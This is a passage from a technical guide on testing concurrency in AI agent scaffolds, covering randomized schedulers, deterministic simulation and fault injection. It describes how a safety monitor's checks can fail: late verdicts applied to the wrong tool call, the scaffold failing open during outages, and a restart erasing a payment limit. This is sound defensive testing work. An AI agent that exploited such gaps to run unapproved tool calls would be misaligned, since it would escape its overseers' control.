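A systematic search gives certainty only if it can finish. A randomized scheduler runs the test many times and picks an order at random each time, so a developer can stop whenever time runs out. For some of these schedulers, the developer can also calculate how likely a single run is to expose a fault. That probability depends heavily on which scheduling choices are made at random.

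### Tossing a coin at every step

The simplest scheduler, which researchers call a random walk, picks among the ready tasks with equal probability at each scheduling point. It works well for *late denial*. Only the order M1 M2 A1 A2 stops the tool, and it occurs only if the scheduler picks the monitor's task at both of the first two scheduling points. That happens in one run out of four, and the other three expose the fault.

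In *Changed after approval*, the rewriting step must come between steps 20 and 21, so the scheduler has to choose the other task 20 times in a row and then choose the rewriting task. With even odds on each choice, the chance is (1/2)²¹, or 1 in 2,097,152.

If each run has a small probability *p* of exposing a fault, a developer needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Here that is 6.3 million runs, or more than 17 hours at 10 milliseconds each, while trying every order takes 22 runs.

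The chance is low mainly because of the preparation steps, each of which halves it despite having nothing to do with the fault. If the coin were biased to favor the agent's task in 20 tosses out of 21, the chance would rise to about 1 in 56. But the developer would have to know in advance which task to favor, and the same bias would make it harder to find a fault that appears only when the agent's task is delayed.

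### Random priorities

In 2010, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, proposed making far fewer random choices. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), takes three numbers: the number of tasks *n*, the number of steps *k* and the bug depth *d*. It then works as follows:

1. Give each task a random starting priority.
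2. Pick *d* − 1 change points at random from the steps 1 to *k*.
3. Always run the ready task with the highest priority. When the run reaches a change point, lower the priority of the task that has just taken a step, so that it ranks below every starting priority.

Bug depth is the fewest ordering constraints that will make the fault appear. *Late denial* has depth 1, because the tool runs whenever A1 comes before M2. *Changed after approval* has depth 2, because step 20 must come before the rewriting step, which must come before step 21.

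PCT exposes a fault of depth *d* in a single run with a probability of at least

1 ÷ (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

For *late denial* this is 1/2. There are no change points at depth 1, so whether the scheduler finds the fault depends only on which task starts with the higher priority. The coin did better, with 3/4.

For *changed after approval*, with two tasks, 22 steps and depth 2, the guarantee is 1/(2 × 22), or 1/44. The agent's task must start with the higher priority (a chance of 1/2), and the single change point must fall on step 20 (a chance of 1/22). No other choices produce the failing order, so 1/44 is also the exact probability. A developer needs 131 runs, which take 1.3 seconds, for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Extra preparation steps still lower the chance of finding it in each run, but only in inverse proportion to the total number of steps.

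### Why the guarantee holds

If a fault has depth *d*, there are *d* steps, b₁ to b_d, that each have to wait until certain other steps have run. Any run that respects those waits and takes the *d* steps in that order exposes the fault.

A scheduler given the list in advance always exposes the fault. It gives the lowest starting priority to the task that will take b₁. When a task is about to take b₂, the scheduler drops that task below all the starting priorities, and it drops the task about to take b₃ lower still. A task at the bottom runs only when all the others have finished or are waiting, so each listed step comes after everything it has to follow.

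PCT makes its choices at random, without using the list, but it produces exactly the same run if those choices happen to match the list. The right task gets the lowest starting priority with probability 1/*n*, and each of the *d* − 1 change points falls on the right step with probability 1/*k*. The choices are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the guarantee. The developer doesn't have to find the list, because the proof only requires that the list exists.

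In *changed after approval*, b₁ is the rewriting step and b₂ is step 21.

The factor is 1/*n* because b₁'s task may need the lowest priority. Suppose b₁ must run after some step of task X, and X has a higher priority but is waiting for a third task. If the third task has a lower priority than b₁'s task, the scheduler will run b₁ too early.

### How the guarantee weakens

Longer runs and deeper faults both lower the guarantee. For a test with five tasks, it looks like this:

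| Steps in the run | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5 (14 runs for 95%) | 1 in 250 (748 runs) | 1 in 12,500 (about 37,000 runs) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 (14 runs) | 1 in 5,000 (about 15,000 runs) | 1 in 5,000,000 (about 15 million runs) |

At 10 milliseconds a run, the last entry would take about 42 hours, so it is worth cutting unnecessary scheduling points from the stand-ins. Burckhardt and colleagues did something similar for threads by placing change points only at operations through which threads can communicate. This reduced *k* by several orders of magnitude.

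The developer also has to choose *d* without knowing how deep the fault is. If *d* is too low, PCT may never find the fault. With *d* set to 1, it always puts the rewriting step first or last, so it never exposes the fault in *changed after approval*. If *d* is too high, PCT can still find the fault but is likely to need more runs. With *d* set to 3, the chance falls from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 194. The 2010 tool avoids the choice by drawing *d* at random for each run.

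A fault can be deeper than it looks, because reaching the faulty code may require a second constraint. If a task uses an object only after seeing a flag that marks it as ready, the fault appears only when the flag is set early and the object is late.

Papers also differ in how they define depth. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) counts the events that must occur in a certain order, while PCT counts the ordering constraints between them. By the 2016 paper's definition, *late denial* has depth 2 and *changed after approval* has depth 3.

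Strict priorities can keep a run from ending when a task polls. If the agent's task has the higher priority and keeps checking the stop flag in a loop, the monitor's task never runs, so it can't set the flag. The 2010 tool looks for tasks that keep yielding without making progress and occasionally lowers their priority. Having the agent's task wait for a signal instead of polling also avoids the problem, as it does in a systematic search.

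### Measured against the guarantee

Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known bugs a million times each. They compared PCT with stress testing, which runs the program under heavy load, and with random delays at the points where threads synchronize. These are four of the results:

| Program | Depth | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
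| Barnes, a scientific benchmark | 1 | 0.0074 | 0.0101 | 0.4916 | 0.5 |
| Pbzip2, a file compressor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.701 | 0.0001 |
| A work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| A component of Dryad, a data-processing system | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.00002 |

PCT found the three bugs of depth 2 far more often than it guarantees. One reason is that a bug in a real program can often be triggered in many ways. In the work-stealing queue, any of several threads can interfere with any of several items, and the measured probability rose as threads were added, although the guaranteed probability fell. PCT exceeded its guarantee on Pbzip2 because the tool always delays the main thread's exit, which satisfies one of the two constraints. On Barnes, PCT fell slightly short of its guarantee because of the adjustments that stop polling threads from hanging the test.

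The comparison with systematic search provides weaker evidence. CHESS, a Microsoft tool that tries orders with few preemptions first, found the queue bug after about 200 runs and the Dryad bug after about 1,000. PCT found them on its 6th and 35th runs. But PCT has a 0.002 probability of finding the queue bug in each run, so it should need about 500 runs on average and was lucky to find the bug on the 6th.

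### Using what the steps touch

PCT treats all steps alike, though most of them can't affect the fault. Two later methods use information about what the steps do.

*Partial Order Aware Concurrency Sampling* (Yuan, Yang and Gu) introduced partial-order sampling (POS), which aims to give every class of equivalent orders a reasonable chance of being tried. POS also runs the task with the highest random priority. In the version described in *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), whenever that task is about to use something that other tasks are also about to use, the scheduler gives those other tasks new random priorities.

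Under that rule, the first 19 steps of *changed after approval* no longer affect the chance of finding the fault. The agent's task must start with a higher priority than the rewriting task, so that it reaches step 20 first. Step 20 reads the arguments that the rewriting task is waiting to change, so the rewriting task gets a new random priority. If that priority is higher than the agent's, the rewriting step runs next and the fault appears. Only one of the six possible orders of these three random priorities produces the fault, so the chance is 1 in 6.

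The scheduler needs information about what each task will access next. Tools for threaded programs can intercept each access just before it happens. On an event loop, a step may access many objects before the next scheduling point, so the developer would have to label the relevant steps.

Distributed systems need another change because the scheduler orders messages, and there may be no fixed set of threads to rank. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) extends PCT to this case. Its scheduler sorts messages into chains, in which each message has to follow the one before, and assigns priorities to the chains. A scaffold that handles model replies, verdicts and tool results as separate callbacks has much the same structure.

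Zhao, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing*, began by observing that neither the random walk nor PCT makes all orders equally likely. They tested a program with two threads of five steps each, which has 252 orders. The random walk produces each of the two most likely orders 16 times as often as any of the least likely ones. PCT with a depth of 10 missed 38 of the orders in 25,000 runs.

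They corrected the coin toss by weighting each task by the number of steps it has left. In *changed after approval*, the agent's task wins the first toss with probability 21/22 and, if it wins, the second with probability 20/21, and so on. Each order then has a 1 in 22 chance, because the weights are proportional to the number of orders that begin with each choice.

Making all orders equally likely still wastes runs if most orders differ only in ways that don't matter. The full method, selectively uniform random walk (SURW), therefore takes a set of interesting steps and makes only their orders equally likely. It chooses in advance which task will take the next interesting step and holds back any other task that is about to take one. All other steps run freely, so every complete order remains possible.

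If the developer marks the steps that touch the arguments, SURW chooses evenly among the three classes of orders, one of which exposes the fault.

| Scheduler | Chance per run in *changed after approval* | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 in 2,097,152 | About 6.3 million |
| PCT, depth 2 | 1 in 44 | 131 |
| Walk weighted by remaining steps | 1 in 22 | 65 |
| POS, as described in *Fray* | 1 in 6 | 17 |
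| SURW with the arguments marked | 1 in 3 | 8 |

SURW needs a count of the interesting steps each task will take, which it gets from a trial run. The count may be wrong if running the steps in a different order changes the program's path, for example by making it skip the tool call after a denial. The possible orders are then no longer equally likely, but each can still occur.

### Which scheduler finds the most bugs?

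In *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts ran an independent comparison of five methods on SCTBench, their collection of 49 programs with known bugs: depth-first search, a limit on preemptions, a limit on delays, a random walk and PCT. A delay makes an otherwise fixed scheduler skip the task whose turn it is. According to Li and colleagues, PCT was the most effective, followed by the random walk and then the systematic methods. An earlier study, *Concurrency Testing Using Schedule Bounding*, had found that limiting delays works better than limiting preemptions.

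Zhao and colleagues compared SURW with other random methods on SCTBench and on ConVul, a set of ten security bugs. They gave each scheduler 20 sessions of up to 10,000 runs per program and left out the programs where every scheduler found the bug almost at once. They then allowed 50,000 runs on RaceBench, which has 15 larger programs with 100 artificial bugs in each.

| Scheduler | SCTBench and ConVul (39 bugs) | RaceBench (1,500 bugs) |
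|---|---|---|
| SURW | 35 | 944 |
| POS | 30 | 885 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 33 | 461 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 33 | 379 |
| Random walk | 21 | 489 |

PCT did well on the first set and worse than the coin on the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute the second result to the kind of bugs in RaceBench, some of which have a depth of 12 in runs of up to several million steps. For such bugs, the probability of detection that PCT guarantees is practically zero. A scaffold test with a few dozen steps and a fault of depth 1 or 2 is much closer to the first set.

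SURW came out ahead even though Zhao and colleagues chose its interesting steps by picking a random shared variable in SCTBench and ConVul and a random region of memory in RaceBench. Its advantage is greatest in programs like one in SCTBench, where 99 threads each change one value and then another, and a last thread checks that the values match. The check fails if it runs after one thread has changed the first value but before any thread has changed the second. SURW found the bug in about 200 runs on average, while no other scheduler in the table found it in 200,000. A scaffold could have a similar problem if many parallel tool calls update a two-part record that a monitor reads.

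### What Fray found in real projects

Fray, a tool for checking programs that run on the Java virtual machine, tests these schedulers on software that people use. It can switch between a random walk, PCT, POS and SURW. One of its developers added SURW in a day.

Many earlier tools replaced Java's locks with imitations they controlled. This often fails because the virtual machine uses the same locks internally. Fray leaves Java's locks in place and adds a second set, which Li and colleagues call shadow locks. A thread has to take a shadow lock before the real one. Fray's scheduler holds all the shadow locks at the start and releases one at a time, so only the chosen thread can continue.

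Li and colleagues first compared Fray with two established tools on 53 programs with known bugs. All three used random scheduling and had ten minutes per program. Fray found 46 of the bugs. Java PathFinder, which simulates the whole virtual machine, found 27, and rr, which controls threads at the operating system level, found 26. Six of the seven bugs that Fray missed were data races, which it doesn't look for.

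They then ran it on 2,664 existing tests from Kafka Streams (a library for processing streams of events), the search library Lucene and Google's Guava library. All of these tests normally pass. Each scheduler had ten minutes per test:

| Scheduler | Tests made to fail | Failures that depend on timers | Distinct bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fray with POS | 363 | 204 | 17 |
| Fray with SURW | 368 | 231 | 11 |
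| Fray with a random walk | 291 | 150 | 11 |
| Fray with PCT, depth 3 | 323 | 198 | 9 |
| rr | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Java PathFinder could not run any of the tests. Fray found 18 bugs in total. When the paper appeared, the projects' developers had confirmed 16 of them and fixed 12.

POS did best here, while SURW found only as many distinct bugs as the random walk, so Zhao and colleagues' ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Fray's schedulers differ much less from each other than Fray does from rr. A developer without a controlled scheduler gains most from getting one, even if it only makes random choices.

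The Kafka bug KAFKA-17379 resembles *changed after approval*. The code that closes a stream checks that the stream isn't already closed, then marks it as closing. If a second thread closes the stream completely between those two steps, the first thread tries to mark a closed stream as closing, and an assertion fails. The bug was about four years old, and Kafka already had tests that could trigger it, but their threads had never run in the failing order. The developers spent more than a week on the repair and eventually redesigned how a stream changes state.

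Only POS found this bug within ten minutes. SURW missed it because Li and colleagues had marked 20 of the 91 memory locations shared between threads, chosen at random. Once they marked the stream's state by hand, SURW found the bug too. Someone testing a safety check doesn't need to choose at random, because the steps that matter are known beforehand: setting and reading the verdict, changing the arguments and causing the effect.

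In Lucene, Fray's main benefit was being able to repeat a failure. A test had failed now and then since February 2024, and several attempted fixes hadn't worked because nobody could reproduce the problem. Fray found a failing order and replayed it on demand. The developers then fixed the bug, six months after the first report.

Fray can't reorder tasks that share a single thread. It missed a bug in a lock from the programming language Kotlin for this reason, and it would also miss races in a scaffold built on an event loop. The results support the scheduling methods, but a scaffold developer needs a tool that uses those methods to control the event loop.

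Fray also lets any timed wait expire at any moment, which explains the many timer failures in the table. A ten-second wait may end before another thread has done anything. Some developers refused to fix bugs that depend on such unlikely timing. Refusing to fix them in a safety check would be a mistake, because an outage can make the monitor time out on every call.

### Letting a language model choose the order

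Random schedulers don't understand the program. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, used a language-model agent to work out which orders are dangerous.

The agent first runs the program ten times and records which threads use which shared variables. It then reads the relevant code and proposes possible bugs. For each one it pursues, a subagent writes a schedule plan, which lists a few steps that must happen in a certain order and any values that variables must have at the time. For *changed after approval*, the plan would put the rewriting step between steps 20 and 21. The scheduler holds back threads that would break the plan and makes all its other choices at random. If the bug doesn't appear, the subagent checks whether the run followed the plan, then revises the plan or stops pursuing that bug. It can try up to five versions of the plan and run each 50 times.

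Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave every tool five hours per program. One competing tool, RFF, uses earlier runs to identify combinations of reads and writes it has not yet tried.

| Tool | SCTBench and ConVul (52 programs) | RaceBench (1,500 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 48 | 769 |
| SURW | 46 | 731 |
| RFF | 47 | 645 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 43 | 489 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 44 | 413 |
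| Random walk | 35 | 439 |

The lead over SURW is only about 5% on RaceBench. Zhang and colleagues ran each tool only once, although the agent's ideas can vary from run to run. They also did not include POS, which came a close second to SURW in the earlier comparison.

REINS had a clearer advantage in the number of runs. On the 52 smaller programs, it needed no more than about 100 controlled runs for any bug it found, while the other tools needed thousands for the hardest ones. But the agent's reasoning made it slower, with a median of about seven minutes per bug, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as the other tools took. On RaceBench, the agent read between 5.7 million and 153 million tokens per program version, though about 90% of them were cached and therefore cheaper. PCT could run a 10-millisecond scaffold test about 42,000 times in seven minutes, so an agent makes more sense when each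 run is slow or the dangerous order is very rare.

The REINS agent found 68 of 100 bugs in five versions of the video encoder x264. It found only 41 without the recorded runs, and 56 without access to the source code and static analysis. A general coding agent with the same scheduler but no set procedure found 46. The random walk found 30, all of which REINS also found, so Zhang and colleagues suggest first running a random scheduler, which takes little compute, to find the easy bugs.

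REINS also found six new bugs in two Mozilla projects, three of which the developers have fixed. One of the fixed bugs, in Firefox's JavaScript engine, had disabled a safety check. The engine checks memory accesses by WebAssembly code (compiled programs that run in the browser) only while a flag shows that such code is loaded. One thread removed the last piece of code, but before it cleared the flag, another thread loaded new code and set the flag. The first thread then cleared it. The next invalid access went unchecked and crashed the program, when the engine should have reported an ordinary error. The engine should have updated the flag and its count of loaded pieces together, under one lock.

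REINS detects only crashes, failed assertions and programs that hang. A tool call that runs after a denial causes none of these, so a test would need an assertion that fails when the trace property is violated. The current version handles only multithreaded C and C++ programs.

### Letting language models write the test

No scheduler can expose a race between two operations if the test never runs them at the same time. Many libraries have tests that call functions only one after another. In *ConCovUp* (May 2026), Cai, Fu and colleagues used language-model agents to write the missing concurrent tests.

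One agent uses program analysis to list pairs of code lines that access the same variable, where at least one line writes to it. A second works backwards from each line to find inputs that will reach it. A third writes a test that uses those inputs in separate threads. If the test misses its target, the agents get up to three rounds to improve it.

For example, inserting an item into a shared hash table may enlarge the table, which changes a variable that other insertions read. To reach both the write and the read, one thread has to insert a new key and another has to insert a key that is already there. Conventional solvers have difficulty finding these inputs because the path runs through a hash function and linked lists, but a language model can often infer them from the meaning of the code.

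Cai and colleagues tested ConCovUp on nine C and C++ libraries totaling about a million lines of code. Its tests covered 68.1% of the pairs on average, compared with 36.6% for tests written by Claude Code without these tools. Giving an agent the list of pairs helped only a little, and most of the gain came from the backward search and the feedback. Coverage also varied with the model used. It was 68.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.9% with GPT 5.4 and 28.1% with Kimi K2.5.

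In an agent scaffold, the equivalent test would have a guardrail edit a call's arguments while another task checks or uses them. ConCovUp counts a pair of lines as covered once two threads have reached them and used the same data, in either order. A test can therefore cover every pair and still pass each time, until a scheduler changes the order.

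## What does deterministic simulation of the whole system add?

The schedulers above change the order of tasks inside one program, but some races also depend on what happens outside it. A monitor that runs as a web service can restart halfway through a task, the network can deliver a message twice, and a machine can crash before it has saved an approval. Deterministic simulation puts the program and its surroundings into a single process, where one seed determines the order of events, what fails, and when. Most experience with this method comes from databases.

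### FoundationDB's simulator

FoundationDB is a database that spreads its data over many machines. Its developers began in 2009 and built a simulator before the database. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *FoundationDB*.

The simulator runs all of a cluster's servers in turn on one thread in one process, whereas a real cluster runs them as separate processes on many machines. The servers run their production code, and the simulator replaces only the network, the disks, the clock and the source of random numbers. In production, a thin layer passes the servers' requests for these to the operating system.

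When a simulated server sends a message, the simulator picks a delay and puts the message in a queue with its delivery time, instead of sending it over a network. Timers and disk writes go into the queue too. The simulator repeatedly takes the earliest event, moves its virtual clock to that event's time and runs the server code that handles it, which may add new events.

One seeded generator makes all the random choices, including the delays, the failures and the simulated customers' requests. A developer who has the seed of a failed run and the same version of the code can repeat the whole run, add log messages and repeat it again.

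This works only if the database code is deterministic, so the developers avoided threads even in production. They run one server on each processor core to use all of a machine's cores. They also wrote the code in Flow, their own extension of C++, which adds features similar to Python's *async* and *await*.

The simulator also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a run went wrong. One of the tests in FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* stores records that form a ring and then runs many transactions that rearrange them, each of which should leave the ring whole. If two transactions interfere, the ring breaks. Checking the ring doesn't require predicting the correct final order of the records, which would be hard with machines failing throughout the run.

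### Making rare events common

FoundationDB's simulator stops and restarts machines, racks and whole data centres. It cuts or slows network connections, and it corrupts data that a machine was still writing to disk when it restarted. The developers once competed informally to invent the failure that exposed the hardest bugs. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", blocks the connections of a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then unblocks them one by one in a different random order.

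Other rare events happen inside the database code, where a simulated network can't cause them directly. So the developers used a technique they call buggification, marking many places in the code where the simulator may do something unusual, such as returning an error from an operation that normally succeeds or delaying one that is normally fast. If a fault needs two events in the same run, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, only one run in a million will have both. If the test makes each event happen in a quarter of the runs, one run in 16 will have both.

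Buggification may only introduce behavior that the code's callers should already expect. In a scaffold test, the stand-in monitor may respond slowly, crash or fail to answer, because a real monitor can do all of these. It shouldn't deliver an allow verdict for one call under another call's identifier, unless the developer wants the scaffold to survive a broken monitor too.

Too many faults make a test worse. If each monitor call has a 10% chance of failing and a failure ends the task, only 0.6% of 50-call tasks will reach the last call, so the later calls will rarely be tested. Zhou and colleagues tune their fault rates to avoid this. They also use swarm testing, which randomizes the cluster size, workload, settings and selection of active buggification points for each run. For example, one run may have many slow disks but no crashes.

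Randomising the settings can also show that a scaffold works only because of a particular setting, such as a 30-second timeout that is much longer than any verdict takes. A run that sets the timeout to half a second would reveal that dependence.

Developers also need to know whether the rare events occurred during simulation. In FoundationDB, a programmer can add a line of code that names a condition, such as a full buffer, and the test system counts the simulation runs that reached it. For a scaffold, useful conditions to count include "a verdict arrived after its timeout" and "the monitor restarted while a call was waiting". If a count is still zero after a thousand runs, those runs have not tested that case, even if they all passed.

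FoundationDB runs tens of thousands of simulations every night, and they usually cover about ten seconds of simulated time per real second. Its developers estimate that they have done the equivalent of a trillion CPU-hours of testing, but this isn't actual computer time, because the estimate gives extra credit for the unusual intensity of the failures. In Antithesis' *We've built bug-free software. So can you*, former members of the team write that users had reported only one bug in a released version by the time Apple bought FoundationDB in 2015. Antithesis sells this kind of testing, and the database had far fewer users then than it has had since.

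### Writing the program for simulation

Developers can make a system deterministic by writing it for simulation from the start, replacing the part of the language that runs its tasks, or running it unchanged on a special virtual machine.

FoundationDB took the first route, and so did TigerBeetle, a financial transactions database that the testing company Jepsen examined independently in June 2025. The blog post *deterministic simulation testing* traces much of TigerBeetle's style guide to this choice. The guide calls for reserving all memory at startup, running the control loop on a single core, and stating explicitly how storage can fail.

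The method also suits smaller programs. Drobnjaković, Kuprešanin and Subotić (2025), in *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains*, tested the code that computers in the Sonic blockchain use to agree on the next block. They put the clock and the network behind interfaces so that the same code could run with real or simulated versions of each. The tested code had 2,411 lines and the simulator about 2,000. Developers can therefore expect to write a substantial second program, although they can reuse one simulator for many tests.

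Developers at the Russian social network VK wrote a replication system as actors, which are objects that react to one event at a time. Kokorin, Chernatskiy and Aksenov (2025), in *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model*, run all of these actors in one thread. They simulate a crash by erasing the part of an actor's state that would be in memory and keeping the part that would be on disk. Their tests can deliver waiting messages in any order because the real system's network protocol doesn't preserve order. If it did, the tests would need a separate queue for each pair of actors and could take only the first message from each queue. A test of a scaffold that receives all its verdicts over one ordered connection needs the same restriction, or it will report failures that can't happen.

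### Replacing the runtime

Few existing programs were written for simulation, but many rely on a runtime, software that schedules a program's tasks and runs each one when it has something to do. If a developer replaces the runtime with a deterministic one, most of the program can stay the same. RisingWave's *Deterministic Simulation* describes how to do this for a streaming database by running all the threads on one thread and simulating time, the operating system and the network. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* covers a program that uses Tokio, a common runtime for Rust. Many scaffolds use Python's event loop as their runtime, and hinanohart's *seedloop* is a small deterministic replacement for it.

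The difficulty of deterministic simulation depends on the language. Go's runtime deliberately varies the order in which tasks run. Amplify Partners' *a dst primer for unit test maxxers* describes how Polar Signals compiled its Go program to WebAssembly to run everything on one thread, but the order was still random, so it had to modify the Go runtime as well.

Amazon uses deterministic simulation to test Aurora DSQL, a database that can run in several regions at once (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026, *Aurora DSQL*). Before building the system, the team described its main protocols in TLA+ and P, two languages for specifying protocols, and checked the descriptions with a model checker. To test the code itself, they built *turmoil*, a Rust framework that simulates lost, slow and reordered messages. They also had to make the code fully deterministic, which included running it inside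 a deterministic thread scheduler. This combines the first two routes, since the framework supplies the simulated network but the program must still be adapted for simulation.

Brooker and colleagues find, as earlier research did, that most bugs in complex distributed systems are in error-handling code, so most of Amazon's simulation tests cover errors and failures. The documented faults in agent software fit this pattern, and several appear only when a hook crashes, a service times out or a guardrail raises an exception.

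### Running unmodified software

A hypervisor is a program that runs a complete virtual computer, including its operating system. If the hypervisor is deterministic, everything inside it repeats exactly, and the developer doesn't have to change the software. Will Wilson, who had worked on FoundationDB, co-founded Antithesis in 2018 to sell this as a service. The company claims that its hypervisor, "The Determinator", will recreate any bug exactly when given the same seed, according to SE Radio, a podcast on which Wilson appeared.

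VMware once sold a feature that could repeat a virtual machine's run by recording everything unpredictable that reached the machine and later feeding it back in. According to *Themis* (2026), recording slowed the machine by only about 5%, but VMware later withdrew it. The feature worked only for virtual machines with a single processor, and *Themis*, a new tool for checking file systems, has the same limit. Recording a run helps a developer study a failure that has already happened, while a simulator can also create new runs by changing the seed.

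| Approach | What the developer has to do | What can still escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program for simulation | Keep threads, clocks, networks and disks behind interfaces throughout the code | Libraries that use their own threads or clock |
| Replace the runtime | Swap the runtime in tests, and remove calls that go around it | Subprocesses and direct calls to the operating system |
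| Use a deterministic hypervisor | Package the whole system so that it runs without outside services | Anything left outside the virtual computer |

A Python scaffold already runs on an event loop, so replacing the runtime is the easiest place to start. A hypervisor is worth considering when the checks are hook scripts, because it can run the real scripts as processes and still repeat the run. None of these approaches can put a company's hosted language model inside the simulation, so the test still needs scripted or recorded replies.

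### A fault at every call

Suppose that 1% of calls to a monitor exceed their time limit. If timeouts are independent, a task with 50 tool calls avoids them all with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The other 39.5% of tasks have at least one timeout, and 8.9% have two or more. A fault in the timeout code will therefore affect users often, even though few calls time out.

Chance is still a poor way to test one particular call. If the agent makes its only dangerous request at call 17, just 1% of runs will have a timeout there, and a developer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A simulator can cause the timeout directly, and then do the same at every other call. In this example, *simulate* is the developer's own test harness and *violations* is the function that checks the trace property:

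```python
for call in range(1, 51):
    for fault in ("timeout", "restart", "duplicate"):
        trace = simulate(seed=1, faults={call: fault})
        assert not violations(trace), (call, fault)
```

The loop makes 150 runs. If each takes half a second of computing, the loop finishes in 75 seconds. With a real clock and a 30-second limit, the 50 timeouts alone would add 25 minutes.

The simulation causes a timeout at call 17 by having the stand-in monitor receive the call but never return a verdict. The virtual clock then jumps to the deadline of the scaffold's 30-second timer, the timeout code runs, and the log records whether the tool ran without a verdict.

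The simulator can also deliver the verdict on call 17 a millisecond after the deadline. By then the scaffold may have refused call 17 and sent call 18 to the monitor. If the scaffold matches verdicts to calls by arrival order, it will treat the late approval of call 17 as permission for call 18, which the monitor has not judged yet. The trace property catches this because call 18 has no allow verdict of its own.

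A duplicated verdict can cause the same mix-up. By contrast, duplicating the request to the tool tests whether the tool acts twice. The test can detect this only by counting each call's effects.

Restarting the monitor erases whatever it kept only in memory. For example, a monitor that limits an agent to $100 of payments could approve a $60 payment, restart, and then approve another $60 because it has no record of the first. The test has to compare the finished log with the $100 limit to detect this, as it does with two simultaneous payments. To fix the problem, the monitor has to save each approval before it sends the verdict. The simulator can check the fix by restarting the monitor just before and just after the save.

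Trying each fault on its own is quick, but trying combinations soon takes much longer. Two faults at different calls can occur in 11,025 ways, which take about an hour and a half to run. Three faults can occur in 529,200 ways, which take about three days. From there on, it makes more sense to use the seed to select which combinations to run.

The figure of 39.5% depends on timeouts being independent, but real timeouts tend to come in groups, during outages. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (Bell and D'Amico, 2025) deals with a similar problem in radio links between spacecraft. Its simulated link has two states, working and blacked out. Before each message, the link may switch state, with fixed probabilities, and it loses every message during a blackout.

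The same model works for a monitor. Suppose the monitor is unavailable for 1% of calls overall, as before, but an average outage lasts for 100 calls. Only 1.5% of 50-call tasks then hit a timeout, but those tasks run without the monitor for about 34 calls on average. If the scaffold fails open, they run mostly unchecked. A test that injects timeouts independently would almost never produce such a run.

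Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested Crewroom, a desktop program for running agents, with both a fake clock and a real one. With the fake clock and scripted model replies, minutes of retries took milliseconds. For the real-clock tests, Joshi placed a small program between Crewroom and the model's provider to cause one chosen fault at a time. When that program answered every request with an overload error, Crewroom took about 260 seconds to give up. It sent 18 requests, but its display never went beyond "try 2 of 10" because the counter restarted after each waiting period. Another test froze the provider's reply for 60 seconds, too short to reach Crewroom's limit of 300 seconds of silence. A fake clock could test that limit without the wait.

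### How determinism leaks

Any new code can make a simulator nondeterministic without causing a visible error. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes this problem in simulators for physical machines. Some of them give varying results even though they were designed to be deterministic, and concurrency is one of the causes.

A small test harness can run every seed twice and compare the traces. FoundationDB's developers repeated only about 1% of their simulation runs, according to *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, a set of notes on one of their talks. That is enough when there are many runs. With 20,000 runs a night, 200 seeds get a second run. If a leak changes the result for one seed in 50, the chance that all 200 pairs match is less than 2%.

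Comparing everything that happened in two long runs takes storage and time, so teams often compare a fingerprint of each run instead. At the end of each run, Bell and D'Amico drew one more 32-bit number from the random generator and recorded it. Two runs that took different paths have probably used different amounts of randomness, and if so, this number will almost certainly differ. *Testing Distributed Systems with Deterministic Simulation* (2018) mentions the same check at FoundationDB and warns that it isn't foolproof. Two runs can start a pair of monitors in opposite orders and still draw equally many random numbers. Bell and D'Amico therefore also compared a hash of the simulation's output, and sometimes looked at individual results.

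In December 2023, their checks found a leak. The flight software used an outside library whose functions passed data to one another through global variables, so one thread could overwrite another's data. The developers had assumed that several threads could call the library safely because its functions seemed to depend only on their inputs, and reading its interface would not have revealed the problem. The same interference could also have produced wrong results outside the simulator.

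Joshi lists leaks typical of agent software. If tools run in parallel and the log records their results in the order they finish, the log changes from run to run. External tool servers may or may not be ready when the first request goes out. Dates can disagree around midnight if two parts of the program use different time zones. Joshi recommends running each scenario three to five times, including once across midnight.

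### Where the simulation differs from the real system

A simulated run tests the real scaffold against stand-ins for the network and the monitor. If the real monitor can do something that its stand-in can't, no seed will reproduce that behavior. For example, a stand-in that always answers in 0.6 seconds won't expose a scaffold that fails when verdicts slow down as the conversation grows.

The way a simulator handles time can also distort test results. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of simulating time for programs that elect a leader among several computers. In one, each event the simulator handles moves the programs' clock forward, while in the other the clock advances separately, in rounds. With the same program, network, workload and seed, the two versions showed very different leadership behaviour. A scaffold test would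 have the same problem if each step of any task cost a fixed amount of simulated time. Adding ten harmless file searches would then use up the monitor's time limit, and the test would report a timeout caused only by the simulator.

A virtual clock can also hide a delay that users would notice. In Joshi's project, the unit tests sometimes passed while the installed program was wrong, and one reason was that a fake clock had hidden a real wait.

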